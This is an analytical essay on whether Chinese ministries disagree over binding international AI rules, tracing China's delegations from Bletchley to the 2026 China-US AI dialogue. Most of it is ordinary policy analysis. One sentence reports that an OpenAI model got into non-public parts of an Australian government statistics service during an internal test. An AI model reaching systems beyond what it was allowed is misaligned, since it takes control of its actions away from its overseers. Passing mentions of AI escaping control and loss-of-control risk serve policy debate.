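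The British science department organised the summit, which was about the science of advanced AI, and Wu suited it as a former AI scientist from China's science ministry (MOST). His selection did not reflect which agency had more power at home, since MOST had lost many of its management duties that March and the internet regulator (CAC) had just issued the generative AI rules. The CAC works mostly on domestic matters and, as Sheehan understands it, has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

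According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them at the last minute. One would expect a government in that position to send someone like Wu, a vice-minister with the right background, so his presence is very weak evidence that MOST had competed with the CAC for the job and won.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. They announced no agreement. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, and the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology.

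The Ministry of Foreign Affairs led the Chinese delegation through its department for North America and Oceania. The delegation also included the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Sheehan lists the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department on the American side, but is not certain the list is complete.

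The change from MOST at Bletchley to the MFA at Geneva is unsurprising. Bletchley was a multilateral summit on a scientific subject, while Geneva was a meeting between two governments on bad terms, with the State Department on the American side. The main agencies involved in domestic AI policy also attended. Each may have insisted on a seat, but the MFA had few AI specialists and would have wanted them there anyway.

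Sheehan lists the Chinese participants in the same order as China's own account of the meeting. The order is a little unusual, with MOST before the NDRC and the CAC before MIIT. The State Council's 2018 list of departments, which explains the signature order of most AI rules, puts the NDRC well before MOST. MOST may have had a larger part in the talks, or whoever wrote the account may not have followed protocol. The list is clearly not a ranking by power, since the Foreign Affairs Commission comes last although top leaders run it.

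The commission's attendance was more notable than its place on the list, because China has traditionally left most diplomacy to state bodies and kept Party bodies in the background. Sheehan would like more Party bodies to attend such meetings, because real power lies with the Party. But this commission covers foreign affairs in general, and it may have attended because the talks were with the United States rather than because they were about AI.

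Within the MFA, the Department of Arms Control now handles AI, and its head is the coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan expected any later delegation under the MFA to go through this department, and thought that would be an improvement on 2024. Both departments belong to the MFA, so a change from one to the other would not be evidence of a contest between ministries.

The choice of the arms control department can be read in two ways, and the title of coordinator fits both. The head of that department spoke for China on the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, so the MFA may have given it AI with inspections and treaties in mind. It is equally possible that the ministry wanted people who were used to long technical negotiations at the United Nations, most of which produce nothing binding.

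### Paris and the safety association

China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, to the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhang ranks far above the vice-minister China had sent before, and he oversees the industry ministry (MIIT), not the science ministry (MOST). An analyst who sees the ministries as rivals would conclude that MIIT had taken over from MOST.

Sheehan offers two simpler reasons. France had invited China early and at the level of leaders, which called for someone far more senior than Wu. The summit had also moved from Bletchley's focus on safety to the wider uses of AI, which suited a vice-premier with an industrial portfolio. He also thinks China had become more interested in these summits.

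The leadership could arguably have sent Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the Party's science commission. MOST serves as that commission's office, so sending him would have kept AI with the science bureaucracy. But Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, and his attendance would have been a much bigger gesture than Zhang's. The choice of Zhang may reflect which industries China wanted to discuss, and perhaps MIIT's importance, but it is weak evidence that MOST had wanted the job and lost it. China signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to do.

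China also launched its AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. Sheehan heard that several agencies had competed to own it in 2024. Policy and technical experts who cared about safety and wanted a single institute had initially pushed for it.

This is the only episode in the record where someone reported a rivalry between agencies, but the account is second-hand and does not name them. In every other case, an analyst has to guess at a rivalry from a list of delegates.

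The association's membership would fit a compromise between MIIT and the NDRC. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and MIIT's research institute, CAICT, but the association is reportedly under the NDRC. MIIT kept its institute and the NDRC gained a new organisation, much as two ministries each got a senior post when Bo Yibo merged the Shanghai shipyards.

Haste could explain the choice just as well. The international network of safety institutes first met in November 2024, about three months before the Paris launch, so China was already late. The people best qualified to run an institute also already had jobs. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, are both involved in the association and had considerable influence on AI policy without it.

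The association is not formally part of the government, and Sheehan doubts that it is equivalent to the British or American institutes in design or mandate. It is also unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members. If the association agreed with a foreign institute on how to test a model, that would not by itself commit the CAC, which runs China's compulsory tests.

### The treaty and the ethics plan of July 2026

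China acted through two ministries at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, and MIIT helped produce an international action plan on AI ethics. Because the two ministries had separate AI projects at the same event, they might seem to be competing over the same policy area.

The obvious explanation for Wang's signature is that foreign ministers sign treaties, and international law presumes they can commit their state without showing special authority. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation at the same conference a year earlier, so the idea already had the top leadership's backing. By the time Wang signed, the MFA was carrying out a decision and no longer had to argue for it.

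MIIT's role follows from its earlier work leading China's domestic rules on AI ethics reviews. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes the plan as released under the joint guidance of MIIT and "relevant parties", which could include the MFA, companies or many others. The plan covers ethics throughout the life of an AI system, risk classification by category and level, and cooperation along industrial supply chains. It asks countries to act on these "in light of their national conditions".

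MIIT also gave itself the diplomatic work of promoting the plan with international organisations and encouraging dialogue among governments, companies and academics. The MFA leads China's AI diplomacy and might resent this, but technical ministries in most countries deal with foreign bodies in their own fields. The plan also stays within a framework that diplomats had already negotiated, the United Nations Pact for the Future and its annexed Global Digital Compact, which suggests that MIIT was not trying to escape the MFA's supervision.

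At the conference, China also made promises that neither ministry could keep alone. China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) lists 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and centres for applying AI that China will build with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League. China will also deploy Mazu, its AI weather-warning system, in 30 countries, which presumably involves the meteorological agency. China's weather service once led preparations for the climate talks because it had the expertise, and it may now have a small part in AI diplomacy for the same reason.

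At a forum held alongside the conference, Zhu Xufeng, who heads Tsinghua University's school of public policy and was speaking as an academic, described two ways Chinese experience might spread. Governments could study China's rules and borrow the parts they liked, or they could write frameworks together for problems that no country can handle alone. The pledges made in Shanghai mostly support borrowing, though only joint frameworks could easily lead to binding rules.

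### He Lifeng and Scott Bessent

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026, their governments announced that they would start a dialogue on AI. Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, had reportedly been involved in setting it up with Bessent, the American treasury secretary. China's finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, so Liao's involvement makes sense mainly because finance ministries deal with treasuries.

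The first talks took place in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer for trade negotiations that also covered AI, according to Caixin. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. In its report on his briefing, the state broadcaster CCTV named He and Bessent as the two sides' leads.

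The MFA handled China's AI talks with Washington in 2024, but by 2026 China had moved them to its chief trade negotiator, He Lifeng. Someone looking for bureaucratic winners and losers would naturally see the MFA as the loser, and might see the winner as the NDRC, which He used to run and his protégé now heads.

The American side had changed in the same way, though. In 2024, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department had dealt with the MFA, but now the Treasury led. Before the New York talks, Sheehan had called He Lifeng the most logical counterpart for Bessent because the two men already handled economic relations between their countries. Sheehan gave this reason before his prediction came true, which makes it better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

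The rise of the NDRC explains the change less well. The NDRC reportedly began coordinating AI policy in 2023, yet the MFA still led the delegation to Geneva in 2024. Sheehan thought the NDRC would be a logical leader for the 2026 delegation, but a vice-premier who outranks it led the talks, through a channel that the commerce ministry speaks for.

Even if one government picked its delegate to match the other's, it is unclear which chose first. Sheehan points out that each government's choice of delegates is part of the negotiation. Washington may have picked Bessent because he already had a working relationship with He, or Beijing may have signaled that it preferred the trade channel. The leaders may also have wanted AI near the trade talks so that they could exchange concessions in one for concessions in the other. None of these explanations depends on a dispute between Chinese ministries.

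Bessent has given the fullest account of what the two men discussed. Mueller (2026) reported in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* that they talked about setting up a formal dialogue. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed on one, and on an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped to begin work on protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups.

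Xi and Trump confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, mentions a communication channel for incidents, and reports that the next round will be in November.

### Two Chinese ministries on the same dialogue

Two Chinese ministries described the China-US dialogue on AI differently within a few days of each other. On 24 September, the commerce ministry's spokesman promised to keep in close touch with Washington on follow-up work under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI "and other channels" and did not mention trade,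 according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Timing probably explains why the commerce ministry placed the talks in the trade channel while the MFA described them as something broader, though the two could also be in a small dispute over who is responsible for them. The commerce spokesman was reporting on a round of trade talks, two days before Xinhua announced that the leaders had agreed to a separate AI dialogue. Guo spoke after that announcement. He was also answering a different question, whether a two-country dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, and he replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel.

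The two governments disagreed more visibly than the two ministries did, and they do not share a name for the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the MFA calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted, and both Chinese ministries and Xinhua kept using "AI".

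### The November round

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know who spoke for China on AI in November. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen, where Xi and Trump were due to attend a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 10 November he expected the meeting to cover methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reported that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing, and a day before the summit neither government had given a date for a separate AI session.

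Xi and Trump met on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and Xi asked for more communication on trade, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. By early December there was no known list of Chinese AI delegates, and no confirmation that officials had held a separate AI session.

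He Lifeng probably remained in charge, since Bessent was still the American lead. The rest of the Chinese delegation would be more informative. Sheehan considers the CAC and its standards bodies the best counterparts for talks about compulsory testing, so their attendance would suggest that the two sides had begun technical work. A delegation of trade officials would suggest that AI was still an item on a trade agenda. Attendance would not be good evidence of what each agency wanted, however.

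The defence ministry and all other military bodies were also missing from Sheehan's list for Geneva, although the leaders have now reportedly agreed on a military question. The armed forces may have given their views in private, as they did before the test ban, or Xi may have decided without much input from them. He chairs the commission that commands them, so he would not have needed a ministry to speak for them in Shenzhen.

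### What China has promised

Most of these statements commit China to very little. The governance initiative, the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement and MIIT's ethics plan have no legal force. The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization is legally binding, but only for membership duties such as annual contributions. China Economic Net quotes Zhang Jian of Tsinghua University as saying that the organisation's core objectives include sustainable development, which he connects with cleaner electricity and lower water use in data centres. Members can work together on such an objective, but it sets no limit on any one data centre.

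The incident channel could become a real obligation, but EconoTimes found nothing public about who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after an alert. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal test. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, Beijing could decide that the incident was too minor to report, and Washington could not point to a published rule that Beijing had broken.

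Bessent's account of the military agreement is also ambiguous. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major military operation should start without a human. The second version would allow a small drone to choose its own target. Without an agreed text, there is no way to tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he considers it a commitment.

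No two of these texts conflict on binding rules. The closest to conflicting are the governance initiative, which supports discussing an international institution, and MIIT's plan, which lets each country act according to its own conditions. But the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed through a different ministry, also lets countries classify risks according to "national circumstances", and treaties often make the same allowance. For example, an AI treaty could require every member to test its most powerful models but let each one choose which agency does the testing.

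The new organisation in Shanghai is also consistent with Guo's insistence on the United Nations as the main channel. A main channel leaves room for others, and MIIT placed its own plan within a United Nations framework. China might have to choose between the two bodies if both tried to write rules on the same subject. That choice between forums could arise even if all the ministries in Beijing agreed on whether the rules should be binding.

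Two agencies would be in real conflict if one accepted something the other had ruled out. For instance, the MFA might agree at the United Nations to let foreign inspectors visit large computing sites, while MIIT published a plan that limited checks to national regulators. Nothing Chinese representatives are known to have said between the 2023 initiative and the Shenzhen summit comes close to this. None of them has publicly accepted or refused inspections of Chinese AI developers.

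## Whether Chinese ministries disagree over binding international AI rules

No Chinese ministry has publicly contradicted another over binding AI rules, but the trade talks showed that ministries can quarrel for years before outsiders hear about it. Anyone who thinks the ministries are divided now has to argue from indirect evidence, and the argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese agencies have different missions.
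2. Their missions lead them to want different things from binding international rules.
3. Public evidence reveals what each agency wants.
4. A disagreement among agencies could change China's position.

The third premise is about outsiders, while the other three are about China. If it alone is false, the ministries may well disagree, but nobody abroad could show it. If only the fourth is false, the disagreement is real, but a foreign government could mostly ignore it.

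### Different missions

The first premise, that Chinese agencies have different responsibilities, is the easiest to defend. The internet regulator (CAC) polices content, while the science ministry (MOST) advises leaders. Agencies also answer for different failures. The Ministry of State Security would probably be blamed if a foreign power used AI to steal state secrets, and the industry ministry (MIIT) would probably be blamed if Chinese AI companies fell behind.

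However, the agencies' missions overlap. The planning agency (NDRC) leads the programme to spread AI through the economy and reportedly also oversees the national AI safety association. In September 2026 the minister of state security recommended more research on computing chips and software, which seems to fall under MIIT's responsibilities. The Party routinely calls for development and security together in its texts, so no agency can easily present itself as representing only one.

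### Whether missions decide preferences

The usual view is that the foreign ministry (MFA) favours binding rules because a treaty would give diplomats a larger role, while the industrial ministries oppose them because companies would bear most of the cost. The debate over the nuclear test ban partly fits this view, since the MFA argued for signing and the military wanted more time.

In September 2026, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) dismissed an American AI executive's call for slower development as "fearmongering", which fits poorly with the idea that the ministry favors limits on AI. But the remark is weak evidence that the MFA opposes limits, because its spokesman was answering a question and defending China is part of his job. The MFA's friendly statements about international cooperation are weak evidence of support for limits for the same reason.

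The picture also leaves out differences between kinds of binding rules. The ministries might all oppose intrusive inspections and all accept weak rules under the United Nations. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes China's global AI proposals as putting sovereignty and state control first. Under the Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The clause doesn't address inspections, but giving foreign inspectors a right to enter Chinese computing sites would be somewhat at odds with its emphasis on sovereignty.

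In November 2026 the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a commentary on global AI governance. It defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI and opposes imposing a single regulatory template on all countries. An official in any ministry who wanted inspections would have to reconcile them with that principle.

The same commentary recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It suggests long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons. A treaty that follows this approach might require every country to test its most powerful models by its own methods. MIIT would have little reason to object, because Chinese companies already have to test certain models before release. All the ministries could support such a treaty even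 if they disagreed completely about inspectors.

An agency's mission can also give it reasons both to support and to oppose binding rules. The table lists some plausible reasons, inferred from each agency's work. No agency has announced them as its position.

| Agency | Reason to accept binding limits | Reason to resist them |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | A larger role abroad and a better image for China | Having to defend China whenever inspectors complain |
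| MIIT | The limits would apply to American competitors too | Costs and lost secrets for Chinese companies |
| CAC | International support for the kind of testing it already requires | Foreigners examining its tests for political content |
| NDRC | More predictable conditions for investment | Limits on the size of computing sites |
| Ministry of State Security | Fewer powerful hacking tools in foreign hands | Foreign inspectors inside China |

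MIIT's reasons would also depend on how far China trailed the United States. A cap on the size of new models would stop the leading American companies first, but it might also preserve their lead. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a September release by DeepSeek, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). An MIIT official could reasonably have changed position on a cap during those months, even though the ministry's mission stayed the same.

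The ministries may also not have formed detailed preferences, because there is no known draft treaty for them to consider. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Washington event covered by China Daily that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, because countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data to negotiate. Sheehan likewise expects the most important safety measures to be domestic for now, with the United States and China doing little in exchange for each other's promises. If Lewis and Sheehan are right, MIIT may not yet have a position on inspectors.

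### What interviews can show

Interviews are the best support for the third premise, because officials may say in private what the State Council's work rules forbid them to say in public. Nobody would have heard about the competition to own the safety association if people had not talked to Sheehan. But he heard only about a contest over ownership, not a disagreement over binding international rules.

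Sheehan warns that rivalries in Beijing are hard to see from outside. He also says that the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. Interviewers will therefore hear too much from officials and advisers who favor international cooperation.

The effect could be large. Suppose 100 people in a ministry work on AI, and 20 of them favour international inspections while 80 oppose them. Four of the supporters and four of the opponents talk to foreign researchers. A researcher who met all eight might conclude that the ministry's AI staff were evenly split, when four-fifths of them opposed inspections.

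Many of the interviews that circulate in English are also with foreign analysts. For *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson spent two weeks contacting a dozen experts on China and AI. He quotes specialists at the Carnegie Endowment and the Peterson Institute in Washington, among others. Their views are useful, but they have no more direct access to an argument between MIIT and the MFA than other careful outsiders. They also sometimes disagree with one another. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies are serious about building AI with general human abilities.

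Sheehan, one of the experts Thompson quotes, also spoke at the Washington event, wrote the guide to China's AI bureaucracy and co-wrote Carnegie's main article on Chinese reactions to a slowdown. A reader who finds his judgements in several places could easily think that several independent sources agree. He is usually careful to separate what he knows from what he has heard, but people who repeat him tend to leave out that distinction.

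### The State Security minister's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for an AI risk control system in a magazine published by the CAC. China Daily reported the article on 16 September 2026, four days after the American essay that the MFA had dismissed. An analyst might conclude that the security ministry disagrees with the diplomats, or that it is a possible ally for foreigners who want limits on AI.

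The content supports neither reading. Most of the dangers Chen described were threats to the Chinese state, including political rumours, cyberattacks, foreign spies using AI to gather data, and Chinese users putting sensitive information into foreign products. His remedies were also mostly domestic. He wanted closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, new laws, and a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. On international questions, he opposed "hegemonism" and technological barriers and supported a fair and open system of AI rules. China Daily's account mentions no treaty limits or inspections.

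Chen's proposals also follow Xi Jinping's. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) reports that Xi called in July for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI risks. Chen proposed three of those four measures two months later, so it is more likely that Chen was carrying out an instruction than arguing with a colleague.

Xi's speech had less influence on the threats Chen described. Dealing with such threats is Chen's job, and according to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), he had already written in *Qiushi* in April about espionage, subversion and the technology contest between great powers, and had pointed to the use of AI in the war on Iran.

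His request for closer coordination may mean that departments were coordinating badly, most likely over who handles which domestic risk. The article appeared in the CAC's own magazine, which is, if anything, slight evidence that the regulator was comfortable with it.

### Red lines and expert opinion

Some Chinese scientists support red lines for AI, and a few speak openly about extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, collects such warnings alongside official statements. It quotes Xi as wanting to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which is good evidence of what China's leader is willing to say. Combining official statements with the scientists' warnings, which are evidence only of what scientists think, makes the government's position look more detailed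 than it is.

Party media do cover these worries. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The editors evidently considered the subject acceptable, but Zeng was not speaking for a ministry.

Other advisers take the opposite view. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI over one concern or another, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). An analyst who inferred ministries' positions from scientists' views could therefore reach opposite conclusions by relying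 on Zeng or on Gao.

Expert opinion is still worth following because it sometimes becomes policy, as it did with the generative AI rules. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on the blog logogram, treats leading scientists' comments as clues to what might happen.

Official texts already mention red lines, but with little detail. The November commentary in *Qiushi* supports safety red lines that nobody may cross, but does not say what they are or who would check compliance. It also says countries should leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

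In a longer article in the same journal, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) went further on the danger, warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the article does not propose slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

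Qing Yuan also complained that countries enforce global AI rules weakly and that the United Nations struggles to coordinate them. Qing Yuan attributed the weak enforcement to incompatible national systems, such as different standards for auditing algorithms and different ways of classifying risk. Countries could fix that by recognising one another's standards, without laboratory inspections. So even an author who takes extinction seriously may not want intrusive rules. Because the article is a Party text, it cannot show whether the MFA or MIIT was more worried.

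### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, several American AI executives said that safety might require slower development, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). Chinese media covered some of this, but the Chinese government did not comment.

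That changed after 12 September, when Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, published an essay proposing a worldwide slowdown. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. The MFA made its "fearmongering" remark within days. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script".

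Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the official anger was mostly about how Amodei wrote about China rather than the slowdown itself. They found that the wider community of Chinese technologists and policy experts was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about the risks of advanced AI and interested in pacing as one response.

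These differences are between official statements and expert opinion, and among the experts themselves. Sheehan and Zhuang do not describe them as a dispute between ministries, and citing their article as evidence of one would overread it. The influential people might work at universities, companies or state institutes, and might all advise the same agency.

The proposal also did little to reveal differences between the agencies. Amodei had tied the slowdown to export controls, which every Chinese ministry has reason to dislike, so even a ministry that favoured limits on AI would have condemned his essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes a similar rebuke to the commerce ministry. Other accounts name only the MFA, and if both ministries did comment, they agreed.

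The state-run Global Times also published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in which a Chinese expert called cooperation the only way forward. Because the same newspaper published both hostile and friendly articles, the tone of such articles is a poor way to sort Chinese institutions into camps.

China also released an updated framework of AI risks around the same time, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Division of labour easily explains the apparent inconsistency between rejecting Amodei's plan and publishing a list of AI dangers, since a spokesman answers foreign critics while standards experts write frameworks. China could also object to limits designed in America and still want its own.

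### Whether a disagreement could change China's position

Earlier treaties are the best support for the fourth premise. Ministries delayed China's entry to the World Trade Organization, and the military may have gained time for more nuclear tests. Chinese views on AI can also change. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) described safety as a rising priority for Beijing, though still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Arguments from agencies and their advisers are an obvious possible cause of that change.

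The main objection is that China's leaders can decide without resolving the ministries' disagreements. Less than two weeks after the MFA's "fearmongering" remark, Xi agreed with Trump to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. This did not mean Xi had overruled the MFA. As Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, neither government agreed to slow anything down, so the ministry had not rejected what Xi accepted. But the decision evidently came from the top. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another speaker at the October event, thought an official dialogue mattered even if it began modestly, because it showed a "green light from the top". Singer and Sheehan's cycle of looser and tighter control strengthens the objection, because the leaders could change their attitude to a treaty even if every ministry kept the same opinion.

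Even so, the leaders rely on others for information about the risks. A briefing from the Ministry of State Security about hackers could influence Xi before any ministry drafted a position, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. Agencies may also have more influence over details than over the basic decision. Once Xi had agreed to a channel for AI incidents, officials still had to decide which incidents to report. The MFA might want to report more of them to build trust, while the Ministry of State Security might want to protect information about Chinese systems. This disagreement could make the channel useless without changing China's official position.

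### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the US government wrongly concludes that the MFA wants AI inspections and MIIT is blocking them. It might spend a year negotiating a draft with the MFA's arms control department before learning that the MFA could not promise access to a single computing site. Meanwhile, it would have neglected the CAC and its standards bodies, which know far more about testing models. It might also relax some chip controls to help the MFA win its supposed argument with MIIT, and get nothing in return.

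Chinese officials who already favour cooperation would find it harder to argue for inspections if American newspapers described them as Washington's friends in Beijing. And if Chinese negotiators knew that foreigners believed the MFA was friendly and the MIIT stubborn, they could use that belief to ask for concessions.

The opposite mistake is to treat a contested position as fixed. Thompson often hears people say that America cannot slow AI development unless China does, and that China will not. The second claim is very weak if it rests on one spokesman's reply to a hostile essay. Sheehan and Zhuang report that some people took the official reaction as a rejection of any cooperation on safety, but the two governments agreed to a dialogue before the end of the month.

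This mistake is harder to notice, since nobody sees the agreement that a government failed to seek. It can also be self-fulfilling. If American officials assume that China will never accept limits and design their policy only around staying ahead, Chinese officials who favour limits will have nothing to show their leaders in support of their position.

How much evidence a government needs that Chinese ministries disagree depends on what it plans to do in response. Asking the MFA, MIIT and the CAC the same detailed question about testing takes little effort, so a government could do it even if it thought there was only a 10% chance that they disagreed. Chan suggests that the two sides begin by sharing limited information about incidents, which would also take little effort. Giving up chip controls to strengthen one Chinese ministry against another would be a major concession and hard to reverse,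 and a difference in tone between two spokesmen would be far too little evidence to justify it.
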